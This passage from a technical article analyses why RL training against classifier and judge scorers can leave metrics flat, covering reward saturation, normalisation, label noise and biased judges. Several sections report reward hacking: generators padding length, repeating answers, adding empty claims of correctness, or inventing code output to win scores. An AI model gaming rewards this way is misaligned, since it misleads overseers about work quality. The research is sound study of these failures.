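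The classic example of this problem is the GAN, whose generator learns from a classifier's gradient. The classifier gives each image a probability p of being real, and in the original formulation the generator minimises log(1 − p). The gradient of this loss with respect to the classifier's logit has magnitude p, so it almost vanishes when the classifier gives the generator's images a p near 0. This tends to happen early in training, when the generator has the most to learn.

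The usual fix is the "non-saturating" loss, in which the generator maximises log p. Its slope with respect to the logit is 1 − p. At a logit of −4 this is 0.98, 55 times as steep as the original loss. Both losses train the generator to raise p, and they differ only in which values of p give a steep slope.

| Reward | Slope at z = −4 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
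| Probability, p | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| log p (non-saturating GAN loss) | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| −log(1 − p) (original GAN loss) | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The table also applies to reinforcement learning, because two similar outputs differ in reward by roughly the slope times the difference in their logits. A saturated reward creates the flat objective that Razin and colleagues describe, even though the scorer's logits separate the outputs well.

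*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a video generator. The scorers are classifiers trained to distinguish motion in real videos from motion in generated ones. Advantages are rewards minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation. When the reward was the classifier's probability, the advantages shrank to almost nothing and training effectively stalled. When the reward was the logit, the advantages were well separated and the generator learned. The paper describes this comparison only in words, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how far the videos were from the threshold.

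In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Gemma2-2B with PPO and passed the reward model's score, r, through various S-shaped functions. They preferred sigmoid(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference response from the generator before training. The difference r − r₀ starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Another language model compared the trained generators' responses with those of the untrained generator, and S-shaped functions that subtracted r₀ consistently gave higher win rates than those that didn't.

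One of the functions was a steeper sigmoid shifted right by three points. Its slope at zero is 0.0004, about 1/700 of the ordinary sigmoid's. Win rates were lower early in training, as expected from saturation, and the generator later began to hack the reward. Early saturation seems to have delayed learning rather than prevented it.

### What group normalisation repairs

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the compression. The four explanations from the first section illustrate this when their logits are lowered by 3.8, to the far case.

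| Logit | Probability | Advantage with logit as reward | Advantage with probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | 0.007 | −1.35 | −1.05 |
| −4.3 | 0.013 | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| −3.7 | 0.024 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| −3.0 | 0.047 | 1.35 | 1.59 |

The sigmoid shifts some weight to the best explanation but doesn't change the overall size of the advantages. Without the division by the standard deviation, the best explanation's advantage would be 1.0 with the logit as reward and 0.025 with the probability. Saturation is therefore a much more likely cause of a flat metric under RLOO, or under PPO with unnormalised rewards, than under GRPO. The KL penalty adds to the problem in RLOO and PPO because β stays the same while the rewards shrink.

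Fu and colleagues also found that their reward shaping made less difference under GRPO. They attribute this to GRPO having no critic, the network PPO uses to predict rewards, which extreme rewards can destabilise. GRPO also normalises rewards, which would reduce the effect of reshaping them, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

Normalisation cannot restore differences that rounding has removed. Rounded to one decimal place, the four probabilities above all become 0.0, so the group ties. In the near case, the same four explanations have probabilities of 0.23, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.69, which remain distinct after rounding. Computer arithmetic can also cause ties near the top of the scale. bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, has no values between 0.996 and 1, so any logit above about 6.2 gives a probability of exactly 1. Very small probabilities keep their relative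 precision in this format, so it does not cause ties near the bottom.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

The pass rate can rise while accuracy metrics stay flat. For example, suppose the generator explains proposed answers to questions, half of them right and half wrong, and the classifier passes an explanation if it labels the answer as right. The AUC depends only on how often right answers get higher logits than wrong ones, so it doesn't change if training raises all logits equally or transforms them in any other way that preserves their order.

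Accuracy and F1 can change only when cases cross the threshold. The table assumes that logits have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and start with a mean of 0.3 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones.

| Change | Pass rate | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.76 | 68.8% | 0.66 |
| All logits rise by 0.4 | 57% | 0.76 | 68.8% | 0.71 |
| All logits rise by 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 64.3% | 0.72 |
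| Only right answers rise by 1 | 57% | 0.92 | 83.1% | 0.84 |

A score increase of 0.4 raises the pass rate by 14 points but leaves accuracy unchanged, because equal numbers of right and wrong answers newly pass. A larger increase lowers accuracy. In the last row, the pass rate is the same as in the second, but the explanations help the classifier separate right answers from wrong ones.

F1 rises in every row, including the one where accuracy falls. F1 does not count wrong answers that the classifier correctly fails, so passing more explanations, whether their answers are right or wrong, can raise it. If half the answers are right, a classifier that passes every explanation has an F1 of 0.67, slightly above the starting value in the table. An increase in F1 with no change in AUC is therefore weak evidence of better explanations.

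Like the consultants in Arnesen and colleagues' study, the generator gets the same reward for raising the logit on a wrong answer as on a right one. Accuracy improves only if right answers are easier to support convincingly. A developer who wants a better AUC needs a reward that uses the labels, such as the logit for right answers and the negative logit for wrong ones.

### Scorers that change during the run

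Some training methods retrain the scorer on the generator's latest outputs. The score metric then compares the generator with a standard that keeps changing, so both models can improve while the metric stays the same.

Suppose training raises every logit in the near case by 1 under the old classifier, and retraining makes the classifier stricter by the same amount. The pass rates are as follows.

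| | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 42% | 12% |
| Trained generator | 79% | 42% |

A developer who measures each generator only with the classifier from the same time sees 42% before and after. A developer who saves old classifiers and outputs can fill in the other two cells. The 79% still doesn't prove that the explanations improved, because the generator may have learned to exploit the old classifier's mistakes, so it is still useful to compare the results with human labels.

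GAN theory gives an extreme example. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best possible classifier gives an example x the logit log(p_real(x) / p_generated(x)), where p_real(x) and p_generated(x) are the probabilities of x in the real and generated distributions. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, every logit is zero and the classifier's accuracy is 50%. An untrained classifier is also right 50% of the time, so 50% accuracy can mean either that the generator is perfect or that the scorer is broken. Testing the classifier on outputs from an early version of the generator would distinguish the two cases.

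Ye and colleagues use this log ratio to interpret their reward, and they retrain the classifier during the run. In one comparison, retraining left a measure of motion at 3.75 but raised the appearance score from 82.5 to 83.1 and reduced the statistical distance between generated and real videos from 472 to 451. Retraining appears to have limited reward hacking, and a developer who tracked only the motion measure would have missed this. The paper gives one result for each version, so the smaller differences could be noise.

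Hallucination Self-Play shows how a fixed test can measure progress when both the generator and the detector change. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven hallucination-detection tasks. The detector's average F1 was 82.5 before self-play, 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. The generator's reward could not have shown this improvement, because the same reward becomes harder to get as the detector improves.

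A control with a fixed generator and the same amount of detector training reached 83.3 after one round but fell to 73.6 after the second. The paper attributes the continued gains to updating the generator. The 9.7-point drop supports this, but the first-round difference of 0.5 points is too small to be strong evidence without repeated runs.

### A reward that peaks at the threshold

For some tasks, success means ending up at the threshold instead of above it. Long, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training*, trained a language model to write rows of synthetic data that resemble a real table. Their method is called TabGRAA. In each round, a new classifier learns to distinguish real rows from generated ones and gives each generated row a probability p of being real. The reward is

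1 − 2 · |0.5 − p|,

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. The method then makes the higher-scoring half of the rows more likely and the lower-scoring half less likely.

A pass rate is the wrong metric for this reward. Suppose half the generated rows have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.9. The pass rate is 50% and the mean reward is 0.2. If training moves these values to 0.45 and 0.55, the pass rate stays at 50% but the mean reward rises to 0.9.

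The classifier's AUC is more informative, and a fall towards 0.5 means the generated rows are harder to tell from real ones. Across five datasets, a classifier not used in training had an average AUC of 0.817 before training and 0.681 after. Extra supervised fine-tuning left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.815. Long and colleagues call this metric "reward-adjacent" because it resembles the reward, so they also report measures that don't use a classifier.

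One of these is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated data would have to move to match the real data. On the Adult dataset, it fell from 0.059 to 0.028 after training with the classifier's scores as the reward. With random scores instead, it stayed at 0.059, so the improvement depended on the reward and not just on more training. On the Default dataset, however, the distance was 0.421 both before and after training with the real reward. In a separate ten-round comparison on Default, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.760, so the generator had become harder to detect, but the Wasserstein distance did not reflect this.

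This reward may discourage rows that the generator should write more often. If the classifier is close to optimal, rows with p = 0.9 are nine times as common in the real data as in the generated data, yet the reward discourages them as much as it discourages rows with p = 0.1. A logit reward would encourage them. This drawback can't have dominated in these experiments, because a measure of how much of the real data the generated rows cover rose from 47.1 to 50.9 out of 100.

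Retraining the classifier also mattered. In a comparison on the Adult dataset, a classifier trained only once became less reliable as the generator changed, and results could worsen in later rounds. But when the classifier is retrained, mean rewards from different rounds are not directly comparable.

### Rewarding the logit

If saturation has stalled training, the simplest fix is to use the logit as the reward. But the logit keeps rewarding higher scores even after they stop reflecting quality. Fu and colleagues found severe reward hacking when they ran PPO with the unshaped reward-model score. After adjusting for length, the trained generator won 0.1% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons with its starting point, compared with 70.8% when the reward was the centred sigmoid. The KL penalty was weak, at 0.005, and a stronger one reduced the problem.

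A good reward therefore seems to need a steep slope where the outputs start and a gentle one where the scorer becomes unreliable. The logarithm of the probability has this shape, but the threshold must be well placed. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts a reference value from the score before taking the log-sigmoid. The paper explains that a reference value that is too low saturates the reward while the outputs are still poor, and one that is too high leaves the transformation with no effect. The shape alone is also not enough to prevent reward hacking, which still occurred with a version of this reward in Fu and colleagues' tests, where it won 47.6% of the comparisons.

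Clipping the logit can bring saturation back. If the lowest allowed reward is −3, 84% of explanations in the far case receive exactly that reward. Clipping the advantages instead, after subtracting the group mean, avoids this because the limits move with the group's mean reward.

A bounded reward eventually levels off, even in a successful run. Fu and colleagues use this plateau as a signal to stop training, because win rates were still high when the plateau began. Plotting the original score beside the shaped reward shows whether the generator has stopped changing or only the reward has levelled off.

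### Reporting more than the pass rate

A developer can detect progress below the threshold by reporting the mean logit and a few percentiles with the pass rate. The upper percentiles are the most useful for predicting whether passes will follow. In the far case, a rise of 1 moves the 90th percentile from −2.7 to −1.7, whereas replacing garbled explanations with ordinary failures might leave it unchanged.

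The mean probability is easier to interpret if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 20% of the explanations it gives a probability of 0.2 are sound. In the far case, a rise of 1 increases the mean probability from 2.8% to 6.9%, so the share of sound explanations would more than double while the pass rate stayed near zero. But the classifier may be poorly calibrated this far from its threshold, where it might have seen few sound examples. Labeling some of the highest-scoring failures would test this.

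Evaluating on prompts near the threshold also makes the pass rate more sensitive. Suppose a fifth of the prompts resemble the near case and the rest resemble the far case. Raising every logit by 1 increases the overall pass rate by about 7 points, but it increases the pass rate on the near prompts by 37 points. The developer should choose these prompts from one set of outputs and measure the starting pass rate on another. Otherwise some prompts will qualify by luck, and their scores will move back towards their usual level even without training. The result applies only to the chosen prompts and may overstate the improvement most users would notice.

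### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold from 0 to −4 would raise the far generator's pass rate from 0.003% to 50% without changing its output. If the reward is the logit, the threshold doesn't affect training, but moving it can still make the metric more useful. With the threshold at −4, a rise of 1 in every logit takes the pass rate from 50% to 84%, as long as the developer applies the same threshold before and after training.

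The threshold does affect training when the reward depends on it. With a pass-or-fail reward in the far case, nearly every group of eight ties if the threshold is 0, but fewer than 1% tie if it is −4. Raising the threshold as the generator improves keeps the rewards informative, but it also keeps the pass rate near 50%, so the developer has to measure progress against a fixed threshold. When the reward is a probability, adding 4 to every logit before applying the sigmoid has a similar effect, because it moves the outputs to the steepest part of the curve.

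Recalibration can also recover lost accuracy. In the earlier table, accuracy is 64.3% after all logits rise by 1, and moving the threshold to 0.8 raises it to 69.1%. But the original explanations could have reached the same accuracy with a threshold of −0.2. If only the right answers' logits rise by 1, the best possible accuracy is 84.1%, because the gap between right and wrong answers widens.

Moving the threshold can correct a real error if biased labels misplaced it. But if the labels were accurate and the classifier is calibrated, a threshold of −4 would accept explanations with as little as a 2% chance of being sound.

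## What do biased labels do to the scorer and its metric?

Wrong labels can leave a metric unchanged in two ways. Errors in the scorer's training labels become errors in the reward, and errors in the test labels used to compute an accuracy metric can hide a real improvement. The effect often depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many are wrong.

Label errors can be random, so that every label has the same chance of being wrong. They can depend on the true class, as when strict annotators reject many sound explanations but accept few unsound ones. They can also depend on features of the output that are unrelated to its quality, such as length or tone, and only these errors change which outputs score highest.

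### Errors that depend only on the true class

Let r be 1 for a sound explanation and 0 for an unsound one. Suppose the scorer accepts an unsound explanation with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a sound one with probability b (the false-negative rate). An unsound explanation then earns a on average and a sound one earns 1 − b. Both cases fit one formula:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) · r.

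Random errors are the special case where a = b. As long as a + b is below 1, sound explanations still score higher on average than unsound ones. The training algorithm removes the constant a when it subtracts the group's mean, so the errors only shrink the gap between sound and unsound explanations from 1 to 1 − a − b.

The covariance formula implies that the first-order gain in soundness shrinks by the same factor. If 40% of rewards are flipped at random, the factor is 0.2. A run that would have raised the share of sound explanations by 8 percentage points instead raises it by about 1.6, which an evaluation with 500 outputs would almost certainly not detect.

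A longer run can recover much of the loss. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect automatic checkers. In one, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. In the artificial case where 50% were flipped, the model learned nothing and the metric stayed flat, as the formula predicts when 1 − a − b is zero. The formula does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

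GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the useful part of its update depends roughly on the correlation between the recorded reward and the true reward. The table shows this correlation for prompts on which 50% or 5% of the generator's answers are right, calculated from error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for three mathematics scorers.

| Scorer | a | b | 1 − a − b | Correlation, 50% right | Correlation, 5% right |
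|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Language-model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The two learned scorers have similar values of 1 − a − b, but on hard prompts the language-model verifier gives a much weaker signal. When only 5% of answers are right, 88% of the answers it accepts are wrong. This may help explain a result by Rad and colleagues, also in the review. With 1 − a − b fixed at 0.3, a code-writing model finished at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when rewards were correct.

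### How labels move the threshold

A classifier that fits its training labels well learns how likely a labeller is to accept an explanation. If p is the true probability that the explanation is sound, the classifier returns a + (1 − a − b) · p. It passes the explanation when this exceeds one half, which means

p > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b).

An explanation needs a chance of being sound above 0.5 to pass, and random labelling errors leave this cut-off unchanged, but class-dependent errors move it. If labellers accept 5% of unsound explanations and reject 40% of sound ones, the cut-off rises to 82%. The scorer's output can then be at most 0.6, a logit of only 0.41. If labellers reject more than half of sound explanations and accept fewer than half of unsound ones, the pass rate stays at zero however good the explanations become, although the ranking is still correct.

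The scorer's threshold also depends on how common each class was in its training data. A classifier's logit is the evidence in the text plus the log-odds of the class proportions. Suppose 10% of the training examples were sound, but 50% of the generator's explanations are. The log-odds of 10% is −2.2 and that of 50% is 0, so every logit is 2.2 too low. In the near case, the mean logit falls from −0.2 to −2.4 and the pass rate from 42% to 0.8%. This shift would not affect a GRPO run with the logit as reward.

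A developer can correct this by adding 2.2 to every logit. The correction assumes that the generator's sound and unsound explanations resemble the sound and unsound training examples, respectively, and that only the proportions differ. It also goes out of date if training changes the share of sound explanations. A rise from 50% to 80%, for example, increases the correct log-odds by another 1.4.

Skewed proportions also make label errors worse. If 10% of examples are sound, the error rates above mean that 43% of the examples labelled sound are unsound. An ideal classifier would still rank outputs correctly, but a real one has to learn the rare class from examples of which nearly half are mislabelled.

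Experiments on reward models fit the idea that the order of the labels matters more than their level. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes training reward models on graded labels, some of which were deliberately corrupted. Systematic shifts in the labels left evaluation results almost unchanged, but random corruption made them worse, and fully random labels prevented any meaningful learning.

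### Errors that depend on the output's features

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a judge biased if its verdict changes systematically with an irrelevant attribute while the quality of the response stays the same. They class overlooking a factual mistake as an error, not a bias. They test twelve biases, including preferences for longer responses, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording and agreement with the user.

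Not all of these biases can misdirect a generator's training. In bandwagon bias, another of the twelve, a judge's scores shift toward a reported majority opinion. If the same claim accompanied every output in a group and raised all their scores equally, its effect would cancel out in comparisons within the group. Length and tone vary between outputs for the same prompt, so a bias toward either can affect training.

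Suppose half of a generator's explanations are sound, a tenth are long, and length is unrelated to soundness. Labellers accept every long explanation and judge short ones with a 10% error rate in each direction. A scorer that learns this gives a score of 1 to any long explanation, 0.9 to a short sound one and 0.1 to a short unsound one. Its average error rates are 19% for unsound explanations and 9% for sound ones. The table compares this scorer with one that has the same average error rates but ignores length. The results are for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, where a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

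| β | Sound, scorer ignores length | Sound, scorer favours length | Long, scorer favours length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 66% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 85% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 81% | 38% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 69% | 62% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 51% | 97% |

Weak optimisation gives almost the same result with both scorers, because the first-order gain in soundness depends only on the average values of a and b. With stronger optimisation, the outputs become mostly long explanations, and among those the score carries no information about soundness. A developer who compares the first and last rows would find soundness unchanged, although the mean score has risen from 0.55 to nearly 1. Intermediate checkpoints would show that soundness rose and then fell.

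Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on decimal arithmetic and added such errors to the verdicts of the program that checked their answers. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with the unmodified checker. Moderate random errors mainly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers that had a particular feature had the same effect, because the models could learn to avoid that feature. For example, when the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

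False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, and progress stalled. When the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the outcome depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. "Certainly" appeared alongside ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while rewarding "python" led the model to write code and then invent its output.

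To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause collapse, and one with a positive value tends to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappear. The initial error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives at the start than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results, possibly because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

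None of these false-positive runs left accuracy at its starting value. The plateaus were smaller gains and the "python" run was a decline.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a fraction e of pass-or-fail test labels is wrong, and these errors are independent of the model's own. The model agrees with a correct label when it is right and with a wrong label when it is wrong. If its true accuracy is A, the measured accuracy is

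A · (1 − e) + (1 − A) · e = e + (1 − 2e) · A.

With 15% wrong labels, a true rise from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 71% to 78%. A perfect model would score 85%. Detecting the smaller rise with 80% probability takes about 600 test outputs per model, three times as many as with correct labels.

A scorer's measured accuracy can exceed the 85% ceiling if the scorer makes the same errors as the test labels. For example, a scorer trained on labels with a length bias can learn that bias and match test labels that share it, which makes its measured accuracy higher than its true accuracy. If a developer then corrects only the training labels, measured accuracy can stay flat or fall even though the scorer has improved.

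When answers are numbers, a wrong label mostly lowers the score, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label by chance. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. To produce the benchmark's labels, GPT-4 had extracted the values and scripts had combined them. Some labels were wrong because of a misread laboratory value or a faulty formula, and some questions could not be answered from the note.

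The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each test label five times with web search and code, without seeing the original. They generally kept a new label when at least four runs agreed, which gave 887 labels for the 1,047 test cases. Of these, 286 conflicted with the original. Three physicians then calculated the answers for 50 disputed cases, one physician per case. They agreed with 74% of the new labels and 20% of the originals.

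A model that gave the recalculated answer in all 887 cases would match only about 68% of the original labels. Four frontier models already scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against those labels, so better models would have scored little or no higher. Against the corrected labels, the same four models scored 16 to 23 points higher. The benchmark's makers have since begun releasing revised versions.

### Biased rewards that reduced the gain

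A wrong reference answer affects the score of every output to its prompt. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates such annotation errors from errors by the checker, and compares random wrong answers with wrong answers written by a model. A random number rarely matches anything the generator writes, so all outputs in the group usually score zero and the prompt provides no training signal. A model's typical mistake matches some outputs, so training reinforces that mistake. According to Gupta and Joshi, model-written wrong answers lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels, and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

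Ye, Tawfik and colleagues measured the effect of real label errors by training two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO. They rewarded one copy for matching the original MedCalc-Bench labels and the other for matching recalculated labels. Everything else was the same, including the 4,593 training cases. On the 50 cases with physician labels, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained with recalculated labels averaged 51.9%, and the copy trained with the original labels averaged 38.4%.

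The original labels therefore reduced the gain from 24 points to 10. The size of this difference is less certain than the published interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points suggests. The averages combine many checkpoints tested on the same 50 cases, so the interval probably reflects variation between checkpoints but not the uncertainty from the choice of cases. The researchers also chose these cases because the two sets of labels disagreed most on them. On all 887 cases the scores were 71.4% and 62.6%, but those test labels came mostly from the same procedure as the better copy's training labels. Together the two tests make a real benefit likely, though each set of labels had only one training run.

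Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, studied a learned scorer's errors directly. Their generator, UI-TARS, operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the task was complete, and PPO used that verdict as the reward. The researchers estimated a and b on separate labelled tasks for each operating system, then replaced the raw verdict v with

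corrected reward = (v − a) / (1 − a − b).

Its average is 1 for completed tasks and 0 for failed ones if the error rates are correct. The table gives success rates on three benchmarks for models trained separately for each system.

| Reward | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdict | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

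Raw verdicts improved every result, so this is another case of smaller gains. According to the paper's conclusion, raw rewards slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, but its results show a rise of 13.5 points. The smallest gain, 2.6 points on Windows, could be noise, since there were no repeated runs.

It is unclear why the correction helped. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another doesn't change the direction of the expected policy gradient, as Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge. But dividing by 1 − a − b enlarges the rewards, which might have sped up learning or weakened any KL penalty relative to the reward. Dividing the raw verdicts by 1 − a − b, without subtracting the constant, would test this. If that worked equally well, the benefit would have come from the larger rewards rather than from removing a bias.

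Some of the gain under biased rewards may not come from the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. The gain from random rewards mostly disappeared on newer problems and was small or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before.

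### Biased rewards that left quality flat or lowered it

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to a flat metric under a biased learned scorer. The team trained each of two generators with GRPO twice, once against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and once against a version edited to depend less on features such as length and confidence. On pairs of responses where style conflicted with human preference, the original reward model was correct only 20% of the time, and the edited one 56%. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in training, graded the results.

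| Generator | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (untrained) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

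With the original reward model, Qwen's quality rose by only 0.05 points while its responses grew by a fifth. The generator had changed, but mostly in ways the quality grade did not measure. Editing the reward model raised the gain to 0.29 points, which supports bias as the cause. The Llama results support this less, because quality improved equally with both reward models and only verbosity and sycophancy differed. The table has no confidence intervals, so it is hard to know whether the Qwen difference would recur in another run.

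Gupta and Joshi list another near-zero difference. Incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20. The 0.20 appears to be the difference between using incomplete tests and using stricter ones. If so, it shows that the errors in the incomplete tests did little harm, not that the generator failed to learn.

Their review also covers a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a generator worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. A judge with accuracy between those levels might have left it unchanged. If the two classes are about equally common, 81% accuracy corresponds to a + b of about 0.4, so errors that depended only on the class should have slowed learning without reversing it. The decline suggests the generator found features that misled the judges.

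Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed such a decline while it was happening in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics without an answer key. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. In the main experiment, the generator was its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with true answers.

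When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions repeated the final answer many times or contained empty claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, the scorer's tendency to answer yes. The damage came from phrases that made a yes more likely regardless of the mathematics, because a uniform tendency to say yes would have cancelled within each group.

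Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The generator found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. The metric declined after a large gain, so this case differs from one in which the metric stays flat.

### Relabelling a sample

Relabelling some of the generator's own outputs is the most direct way to measure label bias, but it relies on the new labels being more accurate than the old ones and not sharing their biases. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues note that their five Gemini runs could all misread a rule in the same way, and voting among the runs would not reveal the error. The physicians' answers provided an independent check, but only one physician answered each case, so the check could not show where physicians would disagree.

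Estimating error rates requires a random sample. Among the 50 disputed cases, 80% of the original labels were wrong, compared with roughly 27% over the whole test set. Reviewing disputed cases is an efficient way to find and correct errors, but it overstates how common they are.

A moderate sample can show whether a reward favors sound explanations over unsound ones. With 100 of each, error rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 give an estimate of 0.7 for 1 − a − b, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 0.8. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the interval would be about −0.04 to 0.24, so the developer could not tell a weak reward from a useless or harmful one. Comparing the rates for short and long explanations, or for plain and confident ones, would also reveal errors that depend on these features and are not visible in the overall rates.

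### Correcting for noise

The correction that Sumyk and Kosovan used assumes that a and b are the same for all outputs and do not change during training. That is often false. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's rate of catching wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generators it checked got stronger. Also, when 1 − a − b is small, dividing by it magnifies the noise and any error in the estimates.

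In GRPO, correcting the rewards before normalisation has no effect, because normalisation removes the shift and scaling that the correction introduces. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections, which they apply after normalisation. The backward correction needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates. The forward correction reweights the update and needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a second model review some of the rejected answers.

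The forward correction worked well when a checker rejected right answers because of their format, reaching 31.2 compared with 20.4 without it. With real checkers' errors, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. When the reference answers reproduced a model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. In Gupta and Joshi's review, neither correction had been tested against false positives that a generator could learn to trigger.

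### Removing the bias from the scorer

Debiasing targets the misleading features themselves. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) added 8,504 comparisons to a judge's training data in which the worse response had an attractive style but contained a serious error. The judge became more accurate on several benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues train judges on similar pairs, in which the rejected response has the misleading feature. Both methods assume that the developer knows which biases matter and can create realistic examples of them.

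Liu, Miao and colleagues edit a reward model without retraining it. The model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, and they reduce the weights along a direction that varies with an attribute such as length. To choose which attributes to edit for a new dataset, they need the responses and their scores, but no labels. Each attribute must be on a list prepared in advance and must be irrelevant to quality. If longer explanations are sometimes better because they include a step that shorter ones omit, removing the reward for length also removes some deserved credit.

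They limit this risk by restricting how much each edit may lower validation accuracy. But if the validation labels have the same length bias, removing the bias from the scorer will lower its measured accuracy. The limit could then block the edit the scorer needs, so the validation set should include some pairs in which the shorter response is better.

### Adding a few correct rewards

Sometimes a few trusted labels are enough to prevent a large drop in accuracy. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the training questions, accuracy remained stable in long runs. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithmic reward may explain why so few were enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the reward, but a wrong answer to which the evaluator gives a probability of 0.001 receives a reward of −6.9. Since the generator can't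 tell which questions come with a true answer, bluffing no longer raises its expected reward.

Egashira and colleagues used pass-or-fail rewards and needed correct labels more often. When they used the correct checker once every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued improved later instead, but preventing the collapse required the correct checker every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Accuracy recovered, but the faulty checker came to accept almost every output, so its pass rate no longer measured whether the generator was improving.

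## Could the training set-up be holding the generator still?

A developer can have an accurate scorer, sound labels and a sensitive metric and still see no gain. Training may have barely changed the generator, or changed its outputs only on the training prompts.

### How much gain the KL penalty allows

Suppose a judge's scores for the outputs to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, and β is 0.1. By the covariance formula, the mean score at the optimum is higher than at the start by about

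var(r) / β = 0.05² / 0.1 = 0.025,

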